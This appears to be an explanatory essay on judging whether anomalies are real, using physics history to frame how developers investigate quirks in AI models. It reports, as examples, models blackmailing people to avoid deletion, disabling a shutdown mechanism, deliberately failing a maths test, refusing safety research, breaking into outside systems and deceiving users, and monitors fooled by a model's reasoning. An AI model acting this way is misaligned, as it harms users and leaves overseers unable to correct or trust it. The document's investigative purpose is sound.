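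An impurity in the ammonia could still have caused this, so Rayleigh made nitrogen from other chemicals. He weighed each sample in the same glass globe. Nitrogen from air, prepared in three ways, weighed between 2.3100 and 2.3103 grams. Nitrogen from chemicals, prepared in five ways, weighed between 2.2985 and 2.3001 grams. The averages differed by 0.0112 grams, seven times the largest spread within either group.

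Rayleigh at first suspected that the chemical nitrogen was the anomalous gas, because some of its molecules might have split into single atoms and made it lighter. Such atoms should soon recombine, but a sample he kept for eight months did not change in density. The air therefore had to contain something heavier than nitrogen. A colleague, James Dewar, referred him to a 1785 experiment in which Henry Cavendish had used electric sparks to remove the nitrogen from air and had been left with a residue of about 1/120 of the nitrogen. Cavendish had concluded only that any second gas could make up no more than that fraction.

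Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay repeated the removal on a larger scale, using stronger sparks and hot magnesium, and isolated argon. Argon is about 43% denser than nitrogen, so an excess weight of 0.49% requires about 1.1% argon, close to the actual proportion, which Rayleigh put at about 1%.

Developers who suspect that a certain reward causes a quirk can also train a copy of the model with a much stronger version of that reward and see whether the quirk grows.

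### The Sun's missing neutrinos

Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce huge numbers of neutrinos. In the late 1960s, the chemist Raymond Davis began counting them with a tank of about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid, deep in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Very occasionally, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into a radioactive argon atom. Davis flushed out the argon every couple of months and counted the atoms as they decayed. He found only about a third as many as the astrophysicist John Bahcall had predicted from a model of the Sun.

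The experiment was an obvious place to look for an error, since Davis was trying to find a handful of atoms in some 600 tonnes of fluid. But when he put known amounts of argon into the tank, he recovered nearly all of it. The solar model could also have been wrong. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect came from a rare reaction whose rate rises with roughly the 24th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, so a centre only 4 or 5% cooler than Bahcall assumed would have cut their number by about two thirds.

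Later evidence made both explanations less plausible. From the late 1980s, a Japanese detector that worked on a different principle also found too few neutrinos. Two gallium experiments then found too few lower-energy neutrinos, whose number physicists can estimate fairly directly from the Sun's brightness. In the 1990s, astronomers used sound waves travelling through the Sun to show that the speed of sound inside it closely matched the solar model, which made a cooler centre unlikely.

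Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed the right explanation in 1969, a year after Davis's first results. Neutrinos come in three types, and the Sun produces only one of them, the electron neutrino. If some changed type on the way to Earth, Davis would have missed them, because the chlorine in his detector reacted only with electron neutrinos. As with the early proposal that heat explained the Pioneer spacecraft's anomaly, nobody had the data to confirm this at the time.

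The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada detected solar neutrinos in 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, using one reaction that only electron neutrinos cause and another that all three types cause equally. In 2002, the Sudbury team reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million neutrinos of all types, close to the 5.05 million that the solar model predicted. About two thirds of the neutrinos had changed type, which they can do only if they have mass. The Standard Model, as physicists then understood it, treated neutrinos as massless.

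Davis's experiment and Bahcall's model were both essentially right. The mistake was in the assumption linking them, that neutrinos stay the same type on their way from the Sun, but for decades many physicists argued over whether the experiment or the model was wrong. The Sudbury team could test this assumption without trusting the solar model because they compared two counts from the same detector. Developers investigating a quirk can get stuck in a similar way if they consider only whether the test or the trained model is faulty. The test may be measuring correctly and the model may be behaving as trained, while the developers are wrong about what the test score means.

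### Bursts and microwave ovens

*A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues, 2007) described a burst of less than 5 milliseconds that the Parkes radio telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. The burst's lower frequencies arrived later than its higher ones, as happens when radio waves pass through electrons in space. This delay grows with the number of electrons along the path. Electrons in our galaxy could account for only about a fifteenth of the delay, and the rest implied a distance of up to 3 billion light years.

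The discoverers first had to rule out interference. The delay varied with frequency as it should for a signal that has passed through electrons in space, and only 3 of the telescope's 13 beams (neighbouring patches of sky observed at once) had clearly picked up the burst. Interference from the ground would normally show up in many more. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that the burst had overloaded the receiver in its strongest beam, and that the software had wrongly marked that signal as interference.

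Other evidence cast doubt on the burst. The discoverers found no second burst in 90 hours of observations of the same spot. Bailes (2022), in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts*, adds that the survey should have contained many fainter bursts, perhaps dozens, for every one this bright, but it contained none.

Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues (2010) then found 16 similar pulses in 1,078 hours of old Parkes data, as they reported in *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*. The pulses were typically delayed by about 360 milliseconds across the receiver's range, compared with 355 for the original burst. But all 13 beams had recorded them, and always in daylight, so they clearly came from Earth. The team called them perytons. The finding cast doubt on the original burst, which Bailes had helped to discover. According to *Fast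 Radio Bursts* (2019), some astronomers came to suspect that every such burst was artificial.

Burke-Spolaor and colleagues gave two arguments that faulty equipment at the observatory was probably not the cause of the perytons, and both were misleading. The pattern of the signals suggested a source more than 4 km away. Four of the five occasions on which perytons were detected also fell within the same three weeks of the Australian winter, which a simulation showed would happen by chance less than 0.3% of the time.

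Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, traced the signals to microwave ovens after the observatory installed a monitor for a wider range of frequencies. In January 2015 the telescope recorded three perytons in one week, and each coincided with a signal at around 2.4 GHz, the frequency of microwave ovens. The team ran the ovens on the site with mugs of water inside. This produced a single peryton, and the team later learned that somebody had been using another oven at the time. The team then stopped the ovens partway through by opening the door. The staff kitchen oven produced three perytons, at exactly the moments when the door opened. A second oven, in the visitors' centre, produced perytons with shorter delays, which explained a smaller group in the records.

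This did not settle whether an oven had also caused the burst of 2001. Petroff and colleagues examined that separately and found that the dish had blocked the line of sight from the kitchen oven to the receiver during the burst. The visitors' centre had a clear line of sight, but its oven produced signals with the wrong delay, and the centre was closed at 5:50 in the morning, when the burst arrived. A known source of false signals casts doubt on any similar signal, but it can't explain a signal it couldn't have produced. Likewise, if a bug in the serving software has caused garbled answers before, a developer still has to check whether the bug was active when the new ones appeared.

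By then, astronomers had better evidence for the bursts themselves. In 2013, a team using new equipment at Parkes reported four more, each with a different delay. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had also recorded one, and Bailes was greatly relieved that a telescope other than Parkes had seen a burst. Unlike OPERA's second run, the Arecibo detection was made with different equipment, and it was also far from the Parkes kitchen. The Arecibo source later burst again, which allowed other telescopes to trace it to a distant galaxy in 2017.

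### Anomalies that nobody noticed

In all these cases, somebody recognised the anomaly before anyone could explain it. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), Lightman and Gingerich argued that scientists recognise some other anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, and until then ignore the odd fact or accept it as how things are.

Lightman and Gingerich take one example from Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets circle the Earth. Each planet moves on a small circle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger one. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always come closest to the Earth when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Nothing in Ptolemy's system requires this, so he chose the planets' speeds to match. In Copernicus's system, which has the Sun at the centre, it follows from geometry, because the Earth is closest to an outer planet when it passes between that planet and the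 Sun. Lightman and Gingerich credit Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus, as the first to call Ptolemy's assumption a problem.

The flatness problem in cosmology is a more recent example and a harder test of their claim. The problem concerns the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to the energy of its expansion. If the ratio is not exactly 1, it moves further from 1 as the universe expands. For it to lie between 0.1 and 10 today, it must have started within one part in 10⁵⁹ of 1. The Big Bang theory did not explain such a precise balance. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed that the early universe went through a very brief, extremely rapid expansion, called inflation, which would have driven the ratio towards 1.

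Robert Dicke raised the flatness problem in 1969, twelve years before inflation explained it, as Lightman and Gingerich themselves report. More cosmologists took it seriously after 1981. One of them, Charles Misner, said that he had not considered the problem serious until inflation came along, because he could not see what to do with it. Lightman and Gingerich's claim that scientists recognise anomalies only after explaining them allows for such cases, because it includes anomalies that a small group had noticed but most scientists had dismissed. This makes the claim easier to defend, but weaker. The flatness problem shows that people tend to set aside an anomaly they have no idea how to solve, which is different from failing to see it.

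Even the weaker claim means that any list of known anomalies is incomplete. An astronomer who listed the open problems of 1500 would have left out the coincidence in Ptolemy's system. Lightman and Gingerich acknowledge that such anomalies are hard to document because nobody remarked on them at the time. Sometimes a record survives, as when Jérôme Lalande observed Neptune twice in May 1795, half a century before its discovery, and marked the observations as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved.

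A developer's records of odd behaviour have the same gap. If reviewers compare a new model with its predecessor, a fault in both will look normal, and nobody will write it down. The records may show how often the quirks people noticed proved serious, but not how many serious faults produced no quirk that anyone noticed.

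## Estimating in advance how often an anomaly matters

There are few records of quirks in models, and most cover cases that somebody thought worth writing up. A reviewer who needs a base rate can get some help from physics, where scientists have measured the same quantities many times and published the disagreements. But those records mainly show how often an apparent anomaly is real, and only evidence about models can show how often a real quirk is serious.

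### How often careful measurements disagree

Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medicine, and comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements. He kept results that their authors had later retracted, because each was the best available when it appeared. He then paired up all the measurements of each quantity and calculated, for every pair:

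z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their stated uncertainties. Measurements of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4, for example, differ by 20 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so z is 4. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and their errors followed the normal distribution (the bell curve behind the usual sigma figures), about 6 pairs in 10 million would disagree by more than 5 sigma. The actual shares were far higher:

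| Field | Beyond 2 sigma | Beyond 3 sigma | Beyond 5 sigma | Beyond 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.000057% | practically zero |

In particle physics, 5-sigma disagreements were thus about 40,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicts. Bailey found that a Student-t distribution fits the data much better. It looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where ν is about 2.75 for particle physics. Doubling z from 5 to 10 therefore makes a disagreement only about seven times rarer (2^2.75 ≈ 6.7), compared with about 4 × 10¹⁶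 times rarer under the normal distribution.

Bailey rejected most of the explanations he considered for the heavy tails. Newer measurements show the same pattern as older ones. Selective publication cannot explain it either, since scientists would have to discard millions of studies to produce one false 5-sigma result by chance. He blames mistakes and influences that nobody had thought of. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. A German team's measurement of the strength of gravity was off by 50 sigma, and it took eight years to trace the error to a wrong assumption about one component.

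In Bailey's model of how hidden errors survive, tails this heavy imply that most teams make only a few independent consistency checks. The tails were much lighter for physical standards that six leading national laboratories regularly compared, but not for the same laboratories' chemical analyses.

Bailey's 2.4% only suggests how often errors alone might produce a gap between a measurement and a prediction, not what share of anomalies turn out to be errors. Two measurements of the same quantity should agree whatever the laws of physics are, so a 5-sigma disagreement between them almost always means that somebody made a mistake. But a gap between a measurement and a prediction can also come from a real effect.

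Suppose that one comparison with theory in 1,000 involves a real effect large enough to show up at 5 sigma, and that errors produce a gap of that size in 1% of the others. That error rate is a little under half of Bailey's, since either measurement in his pairs could be the faulty one. A thousand comparisons would then yield one real anomaly and about ten false ones, so a 5-sigma anomaly would have about a 9% chance of being real. If errors followed the normal distribution, the odds that it was real would be about 1,750 to 1. The true error rate for startling claims could be lower than 1%, because physicists check them harder. It could also be higher, because researchers tend to hold back results that are far from what they expect, so Bailey's data probably understate the problem.

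### Where 5 sigma came from

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5-sigma convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and many of the particles they announced could not be confirmed. Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone produces a 4-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so he expected several of these every year, along with hundreds of 3-sigma bumps. A 5-sigma fluke would occur only about once in 35 years, so he advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects".

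His colleague Gerry Lynch wrote a program that hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated without any new particle. The first physicist to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

The 5 sigma convention took decades to become standard. Dorigo (2016) recounts in *Extraordinary Claims* that CERN announced the W boson in 1983 based on six events, without any statistical analysis. Theory had predicted both its signature and its mass, so physicists had only one place to look. The top quark, in 1995, was the first particle for which they deliberately waited for 5 sigma. In an earlier paper of the same title, Dorigo (2015) called the threshold an ad-hoc recipe without solid foundations.

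### Counting the places where one looked

Rosenfeld's argument rests on the trials factor. If N independent tests each have a probability p of a false alarm, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 500 behaviours and flags every increase of more than 3 sigma, for which p is 0.00135. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99865⁵⁰⁰, or about 49%, compared with about one in 7,000 at a 5-sigma threshold. Tests of a model are rarely independent, because a model that writes longer answers may score differently on dozens of them. The chance of a false alarm is then usually lower than the formula gives, and it can never exceed the number of behaviours multiplied by p, which is 68% at 3 sigma.

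When physicists scan a continuous range of masses, N is roughly the width of the range divided by the width of the peak they are looking for. Grosso and colleagues cite the Higgs boson, which the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported in 2012 at 5.9 sigma. Correcting for all the masses at which a peak could have appeared raised the calculated probability of a fluke about 100 times and reduced the result to 5.1 sigma.

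Deciding what counts as "elsewhere" is harder. A student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the laboratory might count every analysis by every experiment there. A 3-sigma excess that is remarkable to the student can therefore be unremarkable to the head of the laboratory. Grosso and colleagues recommend that physicists always state which definition they used. A developer can count the formal tests for one release, but not the conversations in which staff might have noticed something odd. Repeated testing during training adds chances for a false alarm.

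The review also separates screening from discovery. A broad search for anything unusual finds candidates, so some false alarms are acceptable. Physicists then test each candidate on new data, with a hypothesis fixed in advance. The same procedure works for quirks. If the developer reruns only the flagged test, with fresh prompts, N falls from 500 to 1 and chance is very unlikely to produce another 3-sigma result. A fault in the test could still produce one, because the rerun would repeat the fault.

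### Different thresholds for different claims

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, argued against a single threshold for all discoveries. The number of places searched varies greatly, and some effects are much more plausible than others. Systematic errors also matter more in some experiments. If they dominate a 5-sigma result and the team has underestimated them by half, the result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. Lyons suggested thresholds for 14 searches, to apply after some correction for the trials factor. Five of them show the range:

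| Claim | Surprise | Places to look | Systematic errors | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | One | Not a concern | 3 |
| Muon magnetism differs from theory | Yes | One | A concern | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Many masses | Medium | 5 |
| Pentaquark | Yes | Many masses and decays | Medium | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | One | A concern | More than 8 |

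He offered these numbers to provoke discussion, and their record is mixed. OPERA's 6-sigma neutrino result would have failed his threshold, but he set that threshold after physicists had found the loose cable. The muon anomaly would have passed, at more than 5 sigma with the older prediction, but it has since largely disappeared.

By the same reasoning, a reviewer needs less evidence to accept that a quirk is real when it is the kind of change one would expect from the training. If a developer has just increased the reward for pleasing users, a modest rise in flattery is probably real. A sudden change in the model's arithmetic that nothing in the training would explain is a reason to check the test more closely.

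### Lists of true and false discoveries

Lyons also suggested checking whether false claims are rarer at 5 sigma than at 4. By a rough count, six of the 14 claims in Dorigo's list from particle physics since 1994 were true and eight were false. The top quark and the Higgs boson each appear twice among the true claims, first as preliminary evidence and then as a discovery, so the list covers twelve distinct effects, of which four were real.

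Both 3-sigma claims and all four 5-sigma claims were true, while all four 4-sigma claims and all four 6-sigma claims were false. Dorigo offered an explanation in a 2014 post on Science 2.0. Physicists publish 3-sigma results mainly when they already believe in the effect. When they are looking for an expected particle, they announce it as soon as it reaches 5 sigma. Nobody is watching for an unexpected effect as it passes 5 sigma, so it tends to surface later, at 6, and often comes from a systematic error.

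The true claims on this list were therefore the ones physicists had expected. All six expected effects held up, and all eight unexpected ones failed. Even if the eight were a random sample, up to about 31% of unexpected claims could be true, because eight failures in a row would then still have about a 5% chance (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, though, and a slightly different list would have broken the pattern. Barlow includes an earlier claim to have found the top quark, which physicists expected to exist. In 1984, the UA1 experiment at CERN reported six events that pointed to a top quark of about 40 GeV. They were background events that had passed what Barlow calls very creative selection, and the real top quark weighs about 173 GeV.

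All eight claims that Barlow describes in detail in his lecture *A History of Disasters* were wrong, as the title suggests. A list of great discoveries would be just as one-sided in the other direction. Combining the two could give almost any success rate, depending on how many cases one takes from each.

Famous cases give a distorted rate even when nobody chose them to make a point. Suppose physicists investigate 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are real. All 10 enter the textbooks, along with 1% of the errors, which is about another 10. The textbooks leave out the other 980, which were errors such as loose cables that somebody fixed the same afternoon. A reader of the textbooks would conclude that half of all anomalies are real, when the true rate is 1%. Rosenfeld's survey is more useful because he estimated how many bumps physicists had looked at, not just how many they had announced. According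 to Dorigo, the number of exotic particles that physicists had claimed roughly matched the number of flukes one would expect, which suggests that few of the particles were real.

### Ten alarming behaviours with benign explanations

The best-known collection for models has the same problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the case for model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. It lists ten behaviours that looked alarming until researchers investigated them:

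| What the model did | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic | It took the claims for an attack of a kind it had learned to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | They may have suspected an attempt to trick them |
| Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that users would not endorse | It was overzealous in completing the task |
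| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it | Removing an instruction to think about its own goals cut the rate from 86% to 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in tests | It often treated them as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems | They were unsure which instruction had priority, and stopped once it was clear |
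| Gemini models recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action anyway | They appeared to do what they thought the test called for |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool | The tool was broken, and clearer instructions ended the behaviour |
| Kimi K2 Thinking built the sample problems into a prompt it was supposed to improve | It stopped when it had to note each time whether it was doing so |
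| DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test on purpose | It often read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction |

The ten cases on the list don't show how often alarming behaviours are serious, because the list contains only cases with a benign explanation. Its stated purpose is to "beat the reader over the head" with the point that such explanations are common. Someone could compile the same list whether 1% or 50% of alarming behaviours were serious, as long as ten benign cases existed somewhere. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the list should not change an estimate of the base rate. If these had been the first ten cases anyone investigated, they would suggest with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 26%. The list does show that an alarming action is weak evidence of a harmful aim, and it gives investigators other explanations to test.

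A behaviour with a benign motive can also be harmful. A model that still blackmails people in 18% of runs, or causes damage because it believes it is in a simulation, may have a serious fault whatever its reasons. The explanations may also change. Anthropic now counts reckless actions by Mythos Preview as a milder form of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with calling its overzealousness benign.

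METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is selective in the other direction. It contains 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The catalogue doesn't record how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur.

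### What developers have counted

Anthropic has published some of the missing totals needed to estimate how often anomalies matter. In 2026 it found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light from those in August.

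The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, or one per 120 million searched. The first search had found one per 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high, because it covered only transcripts in which the model might have had internet access.

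None of these figures measures how often quirks prove serious. The scan flagged signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and most flagged transcripts presumably contained nothing odd. A reviewer who used one in 2.3 million as a starting probability would dismiss almost any warning. The rate also depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic rebuilt one kind of faulty test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

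Counts of confirmed incidents also depend on how good the investigation was. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and it classified both behaviors as misalignment. Monitoring can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced them that nothing was real.

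Sometimes the count leaves out a whole area. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first risk report had not considered the platforms on which contractors talk to its models. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. It added that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

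### Stating the starting probability as a range

With so little to go on, a single starting probability would look more precise than it is. A reviewer can instead give one range for whether the quirk is real and another for whether a real quirk is serious. An artifact cannot be a serious fault in the model, so the two combine by multiplication:

P(serious) = P(real) × P(serious if real)

Suppose that between 5 and 50 of the 500 behaviours the developer tested at 3 sigma really changed enough to raise a flag, and that faults in the tests raise false flags on another 5 to 25 (1% to 5% of the 500). Half of Bailey's 3-sigma rate for particle physics would be just under 4%, which is within that range. Chance adds about 0.7 false flags on average. The share of flags that are real then ranges from 16% (5 of about 31) to 90% (50 of about 56). Faulty tests cause many more of the false flags than chance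 does, so improving the tests would help more than raising the threshold to 5 sigma.

There is less evidence for the second range. If the reviewer believes that between one in 200 and one in 10 real quirks are serious, the starting probability of a serious fault ranges from about 0.08% (0.16 × 0.005) to 9% (0.9 × 0.1).

Evidence about the particular quirk moves both ends of this range. If several testers independently report that the model feels wrong, and their reports have a likelihood ratio of 10, the range becomes about 0.8% to 50%. The reviewer should be more worried but is no more certain, because the evidence has multiplied the odds at both ends by 10. If the two ends would lead to different decisions, the reviewer has to say so instead of reporting only an average.

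Better records would narrow the range, though slowly. A developer could log every quirk when somebody first notices it and later record the outcome, even for quirks that staff dismissed. If one of the first 50 logged quirks proved serious, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 0.05% to 11%. If none did, the developer would need to reach about 300 quirks without a serious one to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. Developers could collect enough cases sooner by pooling their logs, provided they agreed on what counts as a quirk and how thoroughly to investigate one before calling it harmless.

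## Checking whether the quirk lies in the model or in the measurement

In the example above, the chance that a flagged quirk was real ranged from 16% to 90%, mainly because nobody knew how many tests were faulty. A developer can narrow that range before learning what caused the quirk or how much harm it could do. Investigators save the evidence, repeat the observation, and then change one part of the measurement at a time to see whether the quirk disappears.

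### Saving, repeating and changing one thing

A developer can usually keep all the evidence it needs about a model's behaviour, but only if it sets up the recording beforehand. This is easier than at the Large Hadron Collider, where a detector can record at most 1,000 of the roughly one billion collisions each second and, as Junk and Lyons note, the rest are lost. For an AI agent, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a copy of the file system as the minimum to record. If the agent also used live websites, they may have changed by the time anyone replays the incident. A language model can simulate the sites, but its replies may introduce artifacts. Investigators also need the exact model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), the software build, and a record of which machine handled the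 request.

The next step is to repeat the request under the same conditions. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so a single repeat proves little. Several hundred repeats show roughly how often the quirk appears, and investigators can then see what makes it more or less frequent. Answers may differ slightly even with the randomness turned off, because servers process requests in batches and batch size can affect rounding in the arithmetic.

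Only then do investigators start changing things, one at a time and roughly in order of cost:

| What to change | If the quirk disappears |
|---|---|
| Automated grader | The grader misread ordinary answers |
| Serving hardware or software | A fault in the servers produced the quirk |
| Test harness (the program that sets up the task and its tools) | Something in the set-up produced it, such as a broken tool |
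| Prompt wording | The model was reacting to particular words |
| Sampling settings | The quirk depends on how randomly the model picks its words |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy from another point in training) | Training added or removed the quirk between the two copies |
| Training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) | The quirk arose by chance in one training run |

A quirk that disappears when the grader is corrected or the server is repaired was an artifact. A quirk that disappears when the harness is fixed may still be real, since a broken tool can bring out a real tendency. If the quirk disappears with a different prompt or sampling setting, it is usually a real property of the model that appears only under some conditions. Comparing checkpoints or seeds helps show where a real quirk came from, but a quirk that arose by chance in one training run is still real and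 will reach everyone who uses that model.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had syntax errors. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) blamed three overlapping bugs in the systems that served the models.

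The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests two days later. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

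The foreign characters came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before choosing a token, the software used a fast approximate method to pick out the most probable candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper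 error in the approximate method. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. An average score can also hide a routing error. Suppose a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly on the right server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and if 16% are, it falls by 1.6. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so even the larger drop would hardly stand out. Users were better placed to notice because the bad answers were concentrated in their conversations.

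Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Anthropic discovered the extent of the problem gradually. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, noted that the company had first reported a 56.5-hour fault in the Opus models and only later the much longer one in Sonnet 4. On 12 September, Anthropic added the older Opus 3 to the affected models listed in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

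Anthropic corrected the routing and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also began checking new software for unexpected characters and running quality tests continuously on the servers the public uses.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when one fault offsets another, as OPERA's clock error partly offset its cable delay, because removing one fault can make the results worse. The latest change is still a good place to start looking, but the underlying error may be much older.

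### Similar cases since then

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, although neither the company's own use nor its main product statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team moved all staff to the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn on parts of the software for some users), which left fewer possible causes. The team also changed the feedback command so they could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer. A small group then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

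Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI retired. A comparison of the exact tokens sent to the model over several months revealed two extra line breaks, which made no difference. A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, had made some answers switch language mid-sentence, for example into Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

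Other complaints concerned real quirks in the model. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if it was interrupted between the two steps. OpenAI planned to train this out of future models. The complaints about Codex had no single explanation, and a reviewer who stopped at the first bug would have missed the deletions.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had a similar problem when its GLM-5 models produced rare characters and garbled text. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, one cause was that the servers could reuse a block of memory while data from an earlier request was still arriving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu AI found different bugs behind similar symptoms. Stray foreign characters are a good reason to check the serving software first, but they aren't enough to identify the bug.

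In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at programming. This time Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model carried on without a record of why it had made its choices.
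- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words.

Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from most staff, and engineers needed over a week to find its cause. The new instruction passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the harm only when they removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Programmers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, had none of these problems. Running the same tasks both ways is an easy way to check whether a problem comes from the model or the product around it.

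### Graders that misjudge

An automated grader is often a language model that checks each transcript for a certain behaviour. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.2% of the transcripts that don't contain the behaviour. In 10,000 transcripts, it will produce about 20 false flags even if the behaviour never occurs. If the behaviour occurs once and the grader catches it, all but one of the roughly 21 flags are still false.

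Subtracting 20 from the count is unsafe because the error rate is an estimate. If the developer measured it on 1,000 innocent transcripts, of which the grader flagged two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or 2 to 72 false flags in 10,000. The error rate can also differ between models. If a new model writes longer answers, which raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, the grader will flag 30 transcripts instead of 20, and the behaviour will seem to have become 50% more common.

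The best check is for people to read the flagged transcripts without knowing which model wrote them. This keeps their expectations from affecting the result, which is why particle physicists use blind analysis. Readers should also look at a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed, since it may have missed cases. A second grader is useful if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each wrongly flag 0.2% of transcripts and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly flag the same transcript about once in 250,000. But two graders built on the same model will probably misread the same passages.

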